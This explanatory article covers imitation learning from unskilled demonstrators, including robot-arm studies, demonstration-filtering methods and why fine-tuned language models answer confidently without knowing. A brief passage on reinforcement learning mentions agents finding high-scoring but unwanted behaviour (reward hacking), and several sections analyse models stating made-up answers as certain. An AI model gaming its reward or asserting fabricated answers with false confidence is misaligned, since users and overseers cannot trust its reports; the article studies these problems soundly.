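# Learning from demonstrators who lack competence: when models copy failed attempts as confident answers

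## What a model copies when it learns from examples

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task by giving it recordings of someone else, the demonstrator, doing it. The demonstrator can be a person or a program. The machine learns a policy, which is a rule, nowadays a neural network, that turns what the machine observes into an action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is useful because people can often show a job that they could not program. One of its early success stories is ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University. ALVINN's network was tiny by modern standards, with 30 by 32 input units for the camera image, five hidden units and 30 output units, and it drove a vehicle across North America.

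Chatbots learn partly this way too. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any passage. They then collect questions, pay people to write answers, and train the model further on those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that what people call asking an AI is closer to "asking the average data labeler".

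The literature mostly calls demonstrators "experts", which implies that they are competent. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define the expert as one or more proficient agents, though they acknowledge that a weak expert introduces errors into the data and that the learner may copy them. Many real demonstrators are not proficient, such as novices steering a robot arm or contractors answering a question outside their field.

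### The same loss for robots and chatbots

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning: training the policy to give the demonstrator's recorded actions the highest possible probability. "Training" here means adjusting the network's internal numbers, written θ, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on models that build job schedules, gives the usual formula:

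$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

D is the set of recordings, s a situation in it, a the action the demonstrator took there, and π the policy. For supervised fine-tuning, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) has this:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here x is a question and y is the answer somebody wrote. One formula averages and the other adds up, but the same model comes out best under both. For each example, both formulas take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the demonstrator did, then flip the sign. The resulting penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text (tokens), so each token counts as an action and the text so far counts as the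 situation.

Neither formula has a term for whether the attempt worked, so both treat a dropped cup the same as a caught one, and a wrong date the same as a right one. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use recordings that contain no rewards, from a demonstrator who "is not assumed to be optimal". They prove that minimising the loss recovers the demonstrator's own distribution of behaviour, provided the network can represent it, with an error bound that shrinks as the number of recordings grows. If the demonstrator is poor, more recordings therefore lead the model to copy that poor behaviour more exactly.

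Demonstrations also usually leave out the demonstrator's doubts. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitation learner receives only the chosen action. If a driver leaned 80% towards turning right and 20% towards left, the recording shows only a right turn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a related loss, in which the model learns to copy the expert's path without learning why it was good.

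### A hundred contractors

Suppose a hundred contractors each answer the same hard question. Thirty are right, seventy are wrong, and none of them hedges, that is, none uses wording that signals doubt, such as "possibly" or "I am not sure". Let p be the probability that the model puts on the right answer, and lump the wrong answers together. The loss is then

$$-30\log p \;-\; 70\log(1-p)$$

and it is smallest where 30/p equals 70/(1−p), which is at p = 0.3. The loss per example at that point is about 0.61. A model that put 0.9 on the right answer would have a loss of about 1.64, so further training would push it down towards 0.3. Hedging fares no better. A model that reserved a tenth of its probability for hedged answers would add about 0.11 to the loss on every example and get nothing back, because no contractor wrote one.

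A model that fits these data, has no other knowledge, and produces answers as often as its probabilities dictate is therefore wrong 70% of the time and hedges 0% of the time. (Always producing the most probable answer, a matter of the sampling temperature, would help if the seventy errors were all different and hurt if they were all the same. For that reason the claim in *What Broke & Why* that an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator is too strong.)

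A real training set is more likely to contain thousands of hard questions with one answer each than a hundred people's answers to one question. But the same network has to fit all of these answers, and the most obvious thing they share is that they reply directly and sound as if the writer knows the answer.

The resulting model is, in one sense, calibrated rather than overconfident. Its confidence matches how often it is right, so it puts 0.3 on an answer that it gives correctly 30% of the time. Minimizing the loss tends to produce this match. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: if scaling up the probabilities of some group of outputs and scaling down the rest would lower the loss, then training has not finished. A well-trained base model thus ends up with probabilities close to the frequencies in its training text, including the frequencies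 of errors.

### What "confidence" can mean

The puzzle arises because "confidence" can mean three things: the probability a model assigns to an output, the wording of its answer, or acting without asking for help or abstaining (declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know"). The contractors' model assigns a low probability to the right answer, writes as if certain, and never abstains.

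In real models, too, stated confidence is only weakly related to internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to answer questions and rate their own certainty from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability the model had put on its chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 means the two move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Ratings were less well calibrated in models that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.287, against 0.191 for base models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, since tuned models often go through other training as well.

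A model can also be much more overconfident in one form of expression than in another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 puzzles that the evidence does not settle. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box and not in the white one; is it in the blue one? A suitable reply is "It might be". The model used the wording of certainty in 14% of the puzzles. When its instructions offered "I don't know" as a reply, it failed to use it in 27%. When asked to score its certainty from 1 to 5, it gave the top score in 80%. These results cover only one small model and one type of puzzle.

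To abstain, a model needs a signal of doubt and a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. When the researchers strengthened the pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence in Gemma 3 27B, the model abstained less. Llama 3.1 70B, however, abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for them to analyse. A model could have a usable signal of doubt and still answer every question, and training on examples written by people who always answer could plausibly produce such a model.

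### When the demonstrator knows more, or less

The contractors' model had nothing to go on except the contractors. Usually there is a competence gap, a difference in either direction between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. That leaves three situations to keep apart:

- The demonstrator is wrong and the model knows no better. The model copies the error, along with the manner.
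- The demonstrator is wrong and the model does know better. The loss is lowest when the model gives the demonstrator's answer anyway.
- The demonstrator is right but the model lacks the knowledge. It can copy the act of answering, but not what made the answer right.

The AI researcher Leo Gao set out the argument about the two kinds of gap in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Take a demonstrator who knows more than the model. Such a person seldom needs to ask questions, so the recordings contain few questions, and the model learns to ask just as seldom. But the model lacks the information, call it h, on which the person acted. The best imitation available averages over everything h might have been:

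$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an action x from this average is the same as guessing a value of h at random, weighted by how likely the model finds each one, and then acting exactly as someone who had observed that value would.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert was told. In its training data, each box is opened half the time and the prize is always found. When the model chooses, it picks each box half the time and then predicts the prize with probability 1, although the true probability is one half. Treating the model's choice as an intervention, and not as evidence about where the prize is, corrects the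 prediction to one half, but this requires knowing what causes what in the task. The problem also disappears if the model is given all the information the expert had.

Gao thought that last solution impractical because too much of what people act on is implicit. He worried most that if the developers leave out one relevant fact, the model will fill it in at random and nothing in its behaviour will reveal this. The gap between demonstrator and model can also be one of skill. Suppose using a calculator carries a small penalty, and the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic. A model that is bad at it will learn not to use the calculator either, even though both were given the same sum.

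Kalai and colleagues quantify a closely related problem in base models. They show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every date in the text is correct.

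A gap in ability between the demonstrator and the learner does similar damage. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. Slow stacking never occurs in the recordings of the person, so the robot gains nothing by assigning it any probability, and it matches the recordings most closely by failing every time.

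Gao argued that when the model knows more than the demonstrator, it copies the person by gathering information it does not need, then discards that information so that its decision is as poor as the person's. He thought this less dangerous than the reverse case, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less capable than it is. One model may have both problems if it knows more than the demonstrator in some subjects and less in others.

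The loss determines only what a model that fit its training data perfectly would do, not how far training moves a model in either direction. Gao cited false statements by GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a sign that the problem already existed, but he ran no experiment. Later researchers tested the idea directly on language models.

### Whether rewards repair it

Gao expected reinforcement learning to favour calibration, unlike copying a more knowledgeable person. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An agent that is consistently overconfident or underconfident collects less reward than it could have, so maximising reward should discourage both.

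This depends on the reward. If the contractors' question is scored with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should always answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point instead, answering averages −0.4 points, so the model should abstain.

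Experiments bear the arithmetic out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and scored it by

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a 30% chance of being right, claiming full certainty earns −0.4 on average and claiming 30% earns 0.09. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, a plain right-or-wrong reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the plain reward left calibration worse than in the untrained base model (0.46 against 0.40), while the new one improved it to 0.21. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports the same general pattern in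 three other small models, with the correctness-only reward producing the most overconfidence.

So Gao was right about rewards that penalise misplaced confidence, but too hopeful about the right-or-wrong reward that most developers use. In the familiar example of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the general tendency and attributes it to the habit of optimising accuracy without measuring calibration.

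Gao also saw other problems with reinforcement learning. A reward that captures what people actually want is hard to write down, and a reward learned from human judgements has gaps of its own. Either way, the agent may find behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted, a failure known as Goodhart's law. Gao thought such failures were more varied and harder to predict than miscalibration. The common method of training by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards might have the problems of either method, of both, or of neither, depending on how hard the second stage optimises. Developers often limit that stage by adding a penalty for moving away from the imitating model. Gao suggested a penalty that is small for corrections to calibration and large for all other changes. The standard penalty, which measures the distance between the two models' output probabilities, treats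 both kinds of change alike, and he doubted that adjusting its strength would be enough.

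## Robot arms taught by six operators of unequal skill

A policy for a robot arm usually starts training with no information about its task, so it has no basis for correcting a clumsy demonstration. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much clumsy demonstrations hurt a policy's performance. Six operators steered simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser, some from thousands of miles away. Two were experienced (the "better" group), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations for most tasks. Robotics researchers still use these recordings, known as robomimic, to test ways of handling poor demonstrations.

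### Success rates by operator group

The effect is clearest in two of the tasks. In Can, the arm has to move a drinks can from a large bin to a small one. In Square, it has to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod, which takes more precision.

The researchers used two versions of behaviour cloning. The plain version chooses each action from the current moment alone. The other, BC-RNN, uses a recurrent network to carry forward a summary of up to ten recent moments, or half a second. Even this short memory could matter, because a person's next move often depends on what they were just doing, which the current moment doesn't show.

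The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each trained policy succeeded. The policies received the object's exact position, not a camera image.

| Training recordings | Can, plain | Can, BC-RNN | Square, plain | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (100) | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Okay (100) | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Worse (100) | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Better and okay (200) | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
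| Better and worse (200) | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and worse (200) | 74.7 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| All six operators (300) | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| One other data set, by a single experienced operator (200) | 95.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

With plain cloning, the policy succeeds more often when the operators who taught it are more skilled. The gap between the better and worse groups is about 27 points on Can and 37 on Square. Giving the policy memory nearly closes the gap on Can but only narrows it to about 27 points on Square.

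These figures are all somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts each time, and kept the best result. They then averaged three training runs, whose results had a standard deviation of up to about seven percentage points. They treated every group the same way, so the large gaps should be real, but a difference of two or three percentage points means little.

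### Slow successes

The worse operators mostly completed the task eventually. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a later study that uses the same recordings, treats every demonstration as a success. The groups differed in how long they took. On Can, the worse pair averaged 304 time steps (about 15 seconds) and the better pair 143 (about 7 seconds). On Square, the averages were 357 and 185 time steps. Mandlekar and colleagues use demonstration length as a proxy for quality, and name noisy movement and missed grasps as typical signs of a less proficient operator.

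Part of the measured gap may come from slowness itself. Each policy had 500 steps to finish. The worse pair's Square demonstrations averaged 357 steps with a standard deviation of 150, so a policy that copied their pace would sometimes run out of time.

A clumsy success can also be useful. If an operator misses the nut and tries again, the recording contains a mistake but also shows how to recover from it. Recordings from an operator who never misses contain no examples of recovery.

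This may help to explain the most surprising numbers in the table. Adding the worst operators' recordings to the best operators' lowered plain cloning on Square from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised BC-RNN from 66.0% to 73.3%. The researchers report that BC-RNN improved in every such comparison. With camera images instead of exact positions, however, BC-RNN fell slightly, from 60.0% to 57.3% on Square and from 96.0% to 92.7% on Can. So adding bad demonstrations to good ones helped the policy with memory only when it was given exact positions.

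The comparison also changes quality and quantity at the same time, because adding the worse group doubles the number of recordings. Two hundred demonstrations from a single experienced operator brought BC-RNN to 84.0% on Square, about ten points more than the mixture of better and worse demonstrations did. So adding the poor recordings was better than adding none, but probably not as good as adding the same number of good ones.

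Several operators are harder to copy than one because they do different things. By default, the BC-RNN policy could assign probability to up to five alternative actions. When the researchers limited it to a single predicted action, its success on Square fell from 78.0% to 58.0% with the six operators, but only from 84.0% to 82.0% with the single experienced one. A network that can predict only one action has to blend the operators' different actions, and the result may be an action that none of them would have taken.

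During tests, the researchers also suppressed the random variation around each alternative, which is similar to sampling at a low temperature. This raised the success rate of BC-RNN trained on the mixed operators' demonstrations from 54.7% to 65.3% in Transport, a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. It made no clear difference on Square.

An operator's skill group only roughly predicts how useful their demonstrations are for training. The Transport task needed two operators, one for each arm. BC-RNN succeeded 22.7% of the time when trained on fifty demonstrations by a "better" and a "worse" operator, compared with 18.7% for two "better" operators and 7.3% for a "better" and an "okay" operator. With camera images, the "better" and "okay" pair again led to a much lower success rate than the "better" and "worse" pair.

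### A test with deliberate failures

The six operators' recordings can't show what happens when a demonstrator fails, so Mandlekar and colleagues made a separate data set, Can-Paired. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. The operator put the can in the correct bin in one demonstration, and picked it up and threw it out of the robot's reach in the other.

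The two recordings in each pair begin in much the same way, and the loss counts the throw and the placement equally, so a perfect imitator would throw away half of the cans. Plain cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time and BC-RNN 70.0%, but each score is the best of 40 tests, which explains most of the difference from 50%. If a policy truly succeeds half the time, the best of 40 tests with 50 attempts each should show about 65%. BC-RNN can learn the task almost perfectly from 100 good demonstrations, so the hundred failures lowered its success rate.

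The bad recordings here, unlike those on Square, contain a definite wrong action at the moment that decides the outcome. Adding more of these recordings would not teach the policy anything about placing cans.

### Rewards did not sort the good from the bad

The obvious remedy is to tell the learner which attempts worked, and offline reinforcement learning does this with existing recordings. The learner receives a reward when a recorded attempt completes the task. It uses these rewards to estimate the value of each possible action in each situation, then favours the actions with the highest estimates. In principle, it could learn from the good parts of a mixed data set and ignore the rest.

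A method called BCQ outperformed plain cloning on recordings made by machines. Mandlekar and colleagues collected attempts, most of them poor, from software agents at various stages of training. On Lift, a simple cube-lifting task, BCQ had a success rate of 91.3%, against 65.3% for plain cloning. On Can, the rates were 75.3% and 64.7%.

On the human recordings, the order reversed. With all six operators' Square demonstrations, plain cloning succeeded 52.7% of the time and BCQ 14.0%. CQL, another method, which makes cautious estimates of an action's value, succeeded 0.7% of the time. Every operator eventually completed the task, so the rewards showed little beyond how soon success came. But BCQ and CQL also did worse than plain cloning on Can-Paired, where the rewards marked exactly which half of the demonstrations to ignore. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time there and CQL 6.0%.

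The researchers traced BCQ's failure to its value estimates. BCQ proposes actions like those in the recordings, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. The researchers gave the part that proposes actions the same design as their plain cloning policy, so the two methods differed only in how they chose among the proposals. With the six operators' data, plain cloning, which picked at random, succeeded on 86.0% of attempts at the Can task, while BCQ succeeded on 12.0%.

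One hybrid, IRIS, did slightly better than cloning on Can-Paired, reaching 75.3%. It uses value estimates only to choose short-term goals and leaves the movements to a cloned policy with memory. The methods all date from 2021 or earlier, and the researchers tuned CQL mainly on machine-generated data, so the results don't settle what offline reinforcement learning can do with human demonstrations. But they show that correct reward labels are not enough if the learner can't turn them into sound value estimates.

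### How to estimate what one demonstration does

Filtering removes bad demonstrations before training and leaves the training method unchanged. Other researchers have instead kept all of the Square recordings and weighted them by each operator's estimated skill, or have trained robots on failures labeled as failures. The difficulty with filtering is deciding which demonstrations to remove.

Whether the weaker operators' demonstrations do harm depends on the learning algorithm. In the table above, keeping only the better operators on Square would raise plain cloning from 52.7% to 58.7% but lower BC-RNN from 78.0% to 66.0%.

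A direct test would be to leave out one demonstration, train again, and see whether the new policy succeeds more often. Repeating this for hundreds of demonstrations would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, and Agia and colleagues apply them to robots.

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task, for example 100 times. Give each attempt τ a score R(τ) of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.
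2. Take one action from one demonstration. Calculate how the network's internal numbers θ would shift if training gave this action slightly more weight.
3. Calculate whether that shift would make an action in one of the policy's own attempts more or less probable.
4. Add up these effects over all the actions in the demonstration and the attempt. Multiply the sum by the attempt's score, and average over all attempts.
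5. Rank the demonstrations by the result, drop those at the bottom, and train again.

The second and third steps together give the influence of a demonstrated action a, taken in situation s, on an action a′ that the policy took in situation s′:

$$\Psi_a = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(s,a)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on the demonstrated action, and its gradient (∇) gives the direction in which that action pushes the network's numbers. The matrix H describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold those numbers in place, so multiplying by its inverse turns the push into an actual shift. The first gradient then shows whether the shift makes a′ more probable. The fourth step gives the score of a whole demonstration ξ:

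$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\right]$$

T is the number of steps in an attempt. Suppose, to invent an example, that a demonstration's total influence divided by T is 0.2 on one successful attempt and 0.5 on one failed attempt. The demonstration makes both attempts more likely, but it has a larger effect on the failed one. Its score is (0.2 − 0.5)/2, or −0.15, which suggests that removing it would help.

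The calculation needs no model of how cans, nuts and grippers behave. The probability of a whole attempt depends on the policy's choices and on how the world responds to them, but θ directly affects only the choices. When the researchers differentiate the logarithm of that probability with respect to θ, the terms for the world's responses drop out and only the action probabilities remain. Reinforcement learning has long used the same step.

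The estimate is still rough. It assumes that the effect of removing several demonstrations is the sum of the effects of removing each one. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers also compress the gradients and, for the networks they use, replace the exact action probability with a simpler stand-in. Even then, scoring a full data set takes about as much computation as training a policy. But filtering needs only a sensible ranking of the demonstrations, so the scores don't have to be exact. On Lift and Square the ranking settled after 25 to 50 attempts by the policy, and on Transport after 50 to 100.

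### When removing demonstrations helps

Agia and colleagues tested their method, CUPID, on the six operators' recordings of Lift, Square and Transport. They trained diffusion policies, a newer design that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They gave CUPID data from 100 attempts per task and measured success over 500 attempts spread across the last ten saved versions of each policy, a stricter test than scoring only the best version.

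The benefit of filtering depended on the task. On Lift, the policy succeeded every time when trained on all the data, and about 15% of it would have been enough. On Transport, the hardest of the three tasks, filtering improved the policy considerably. A variant of CUPID that also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores beat the published diffusion policy on that task using fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

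The researchers also filtered by the true quality labels, dropping the least skilled operators' recordings first. On two of the three tasks, success fell consistently as they removed more recordings. This agrees with the BC-RNN results. A capable learner can learn something from a poor operator's successes, and it loses that benefit when they are filtered out.

Later work showed that the finding on Square depends on how demonstrations are selected, and that some of them were dispensable. CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can keep many that support the same successful attempts and discard an unusual one that supports a different attempt. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead records each demonstration's effect on every attempt. From the demonstrations that favour success on balance, it prioritises those whose effects differ from the effects of demonstrations already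 chosen. A policy trained on half of the Square training set, selected this way, outperformed one trained on the whole set and beat one trained on CUPID's half by 14.2 points.

Agia and colleagues gave CUPID 25 attempts per task on a real robot arm to learn from, and tested each resulting policy on 25 attempts. One task was to tie a rope around a cleat in a figure of eight. Its 160 demonstrations had four quality levels, and the lower ones included uneven progress and retries. CUPID raised the success rate by an average of 38% over the unfiltered policy, and adding the penalty for erratic scores raised it further. The low-quality demonstrations did seem to be the problem in this task.

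In two other tasks, the harmful demonstrations were competent. In the first, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations, and picked it up and moved it first in 40. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot could not see, and sliding became unreliable. The unfiltered policy slid the bin every time and always failed. After CUPID, the policy picked up the bin more often and succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

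In the second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without dropping another book that sometimes lay on top of it. The background was white in most demonstrations where a simple horizontal pull was right. The policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, and succeeded in 44% of the tests. Filtering the demonstrations with CUPID raised this to 84%, because it removed many of those that paired a white background with a horizontal pull.

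A score based on how neat a demonstration looks fails in both cases. Sliding the bin is smoother and more predictable than picking it up, so the quality measures the researchers tested kept too many sliding demonstrations. Influence functions measure how a demonstration affects this policy in these conditions, which can be quite different from how competent the demonstrator is.

The researchers also tested whether broad prior training protects a robot policy from poor demonstrations, using π0, a general-purpose model trained on many robot tasks. After further training on the unfiltered data for the rope and the bin, π0 could not complete either task reliably. Training it on the data that CUPID had chosen for the smaller policies improved its performance substantially. This test is closer to the case where a model may be more competent than its demonstrators, and π0 still tended to copy them.

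### Filtering with a few good examples

CUPID needs a robot that attempts the task, and someone or something to judge the results. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start from a handful of demonstrations already known to be good. They ask which of the other recordings would push the policy in the same direction. Each demonstrated action receives the score

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\,\in\, D_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

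where D_val is the set of good demonstrations and g is the gradient of the log-probability of an action, scaled to length 1. The score is near 1 if training on the action would change the network in almost the same way as training on some known good action. The method leaves out the matrix H altogether, which makes it cheaper.

Because the method takes the maximum, it compares a grasp with the most relevant good grasp and doesn't average in reaching and lifting. The researchers then average the scores within each recording and keep or discard the whole recording. When they selected single actions instead, they got many grasping moments and too little of everything else.

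They tested the method on Can-Paired, with ten successful demonstrations as the reference set. Of the recorded moments it kept, 99.4% came from successful demonstrations, compared with 55.4% in the unfiltered data. The policy trained on those moments succeeded 99.2% of the time. A policy trained with the best competing filter, which compares patterns of motion in the video, succeeded 76.0% of the time. Ten examples of success were therefore enough to separate out almost all the failures that neither cloning nor offline reinforcement learning could handle in 2021.

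To teach a real arm to grasp a banana, the researchers used 60 good demonstrations and 40 in which the gripper went to an unsuitable place or turned the wrong way. The filter's accuracy was lower, at 83.6%, but the policy trained with it succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the policy trained with the best competing filter.

Two features of the design made the test easier. The researchers set the filter to keep exactly as many demonstrations as there were successful ones. Someone filtering an unlabelled data set would have to guess that number, and Lee and colleagues recommend trying several. On Can-Paired, the researchers also cut the approach to the can from the reference examples, because good and bad demonstrations share that part, but they left it in for the competing methods, which did poorly without it.

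A deeper problem is that the method favours recordings that should lower the loss on the good examples, and a lower loss does not guarantee a more successful robot. Mandlekar and colleagues found an extreme case on the Square task. They set aside 30% of the single experienced operator's demonstrations and picked the version of the policy with the lowest loss on them. It succeeded 2.7% of the time, while the best version from the same training runs succeeded 80.7% of the time. This result concerns when to stop training rather than which data to use, so it doesn't refute the filter. But it means that success rates measured on a robot are better evidence for the filter than the reasoning behind it.

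When no reference set exists, the policy's own attempts can replace it. Lee and colleagues trained a policy to open a cabinet from 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations, and it succeeded in five of 20 attempts. They then raised the scores of demonstrations that resembled the five successes and lowered the scores of those that resembled the 15 failures. A policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations did better than one trained on all 150. This version of the method is close to CUPID.

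### Filters that miss the harmful errors

Influence functions take a lot of computation, and many simpler scores are available. One could, for example, score demonstrations by how jerky they are and discard the worst. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) tested seven such scores. In a simple simulator, a scripted controller produced demonstrations of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Bedi then spoiled 40% of the demonstrations in known ways and kept that information out of the scoring.

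In one experiment the defects were subtle, such as shaky movement, a tremor, or a recording that stopped halfway. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the object while the arm was still carrying it. After filtering, Bedi trained each policy on 150 of the remaining demonstrations, so that the amount of data could not explain differences between the filters.

Dropping the object did more harm, cutting the policy's success rate from 62.7% with only clean demonstrations to 36.0% with the spoiled data. The table shows how the seven filters performed. Detection is the chance that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random spoiled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

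| Score | What it uses | Detection | Policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Path of the arm and object, and actions | 0.86 | 48.0 |
| Trajectory alignment | Path of the arm and object | 0.76 | 37.3 |
| Isolation forest (finds outliers) | Actions only | 0.54 | 35.3 |
| Length | Actions only | 0.50 | 38.7 |
| Entropy (variability) | Actions only | 0.47 | 30.7 |
| Ensemble | Actions only | 0.29 | 32.0 |
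| Smoothness | Actions only | 0.24 | 27.3 |

None of the scores that use only actions detected the dropped objects. The spoiled demonstrations tended to score better on smoothness than the clean ones. The nearest-neighbour score, which compares each demonstration with the most similar others, recovered about a third of the lost success. Trajectory alignment detected the defect nearly as well but hardly improved the policy. A filter also discards some good demonstrations, and it matters which ones.

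On the subtle defects, the isolation forest had a detection score of 0.97 and raised the policy's success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% reached with clean data. Filtering by smoothness raised it to 70.0% even though it detected defects no better than guessing, which is one more reason to distrust detection scores. But the success rates varied widely between training runs, by as much as 20 points for one filter.

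Bedi explains the contrast by how errors combine when a policy learns from many demonstrations at once. Shaky movements are mostly independent errors, so they largely cancel when one operator's hand drifts left and another's drifts right. Opening the gripper too early is a shared error that occurs in the same part of the task, so adding demonstrations doesn't average it out. This fits the difference between the six operators' clumsy successes and the thrown cans. It can't be the whole explanation, because the subtle defects still lowered performance by about 17 points when nobody removed them, and a recording that stops halfway isn't a random error.

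The audit is narrow, and Bedi acknowledges most of its limits. It covers one toy task with artificial defects and three training runs per condition. The apparent harm from the smoothness and entropy scores is within the variation between runs. Bedi also chose the early-release defect partly because it would be hard to see in the actions alone. A dropped object never reaches the goal, so checking whether each demonstration succeeded would have caught every case. None of the seven scores used the outcome, and none was an influence function. The thrown cans in Can-Paired are a similar defect, and the gradient-based filter found nearly all of them. The audit is therefore a good argument against easily computed scores that ignore where the arm went, but a much weaker argument against filtering in general.

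Agia and colleagues report that plausible measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than picking demonstrations at random. Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison with a real arm, choosing 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to add to ten real ones. A filter that kept the demonstrations most similar to past successes had lower success rates than random choice on two of three tasks (5.0% against 7.5%, and 50.0% against 57.5%) and a much higher one on the third (60.0% against 12.5%). With 40 attempts per task, the two shortfalls are only one and three attempts and could easily be chance. CUPID reached 75.0%, 65.0% and 80.0% on the same three tasks. On two of them, its lead over random choice is far too large to be luck.

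## Language models that learn to answer without knowing

The simplest filter for robot demonstrations keeps only the successful ones. The equivalent for language models is to keep only correct answers, but a model trained on those can still learn to make up answers if the demonstrators knew things that it did not.

### Schulman's argument

In a 2023 talk on truthfulness, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described a base model as a store of facts and supervised fine-tuning as teaching a function that reads from the store. If the store contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report a stored fact. If the store lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on that question with the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to produce a title it has not stored,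 which is Gao's point about missing information applied to facts.

The opposite problem arises when the demonstrator knows less than the model. According to The Decoder, Schulman warned that training on incorrect answers can lead a model to withhold what it knows. Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained on the replies of one of OpenAI's GPT models. If the GPT model declined a question because it lacked the answer, the model trained on its replies may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

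People who write training answers can't easily avoid either problem, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same trouble when a program writes the answers, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make up more facts.

Goldberg pointed out that when the model lacks the fact, it may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but is of little use, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg called the argument provable, but it shows only the direction of the training's effect, not its size. Readers of the post objected on this ground. One noted that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than base models. Others asked why a network that can change all of its weights would not learn the missing fact.

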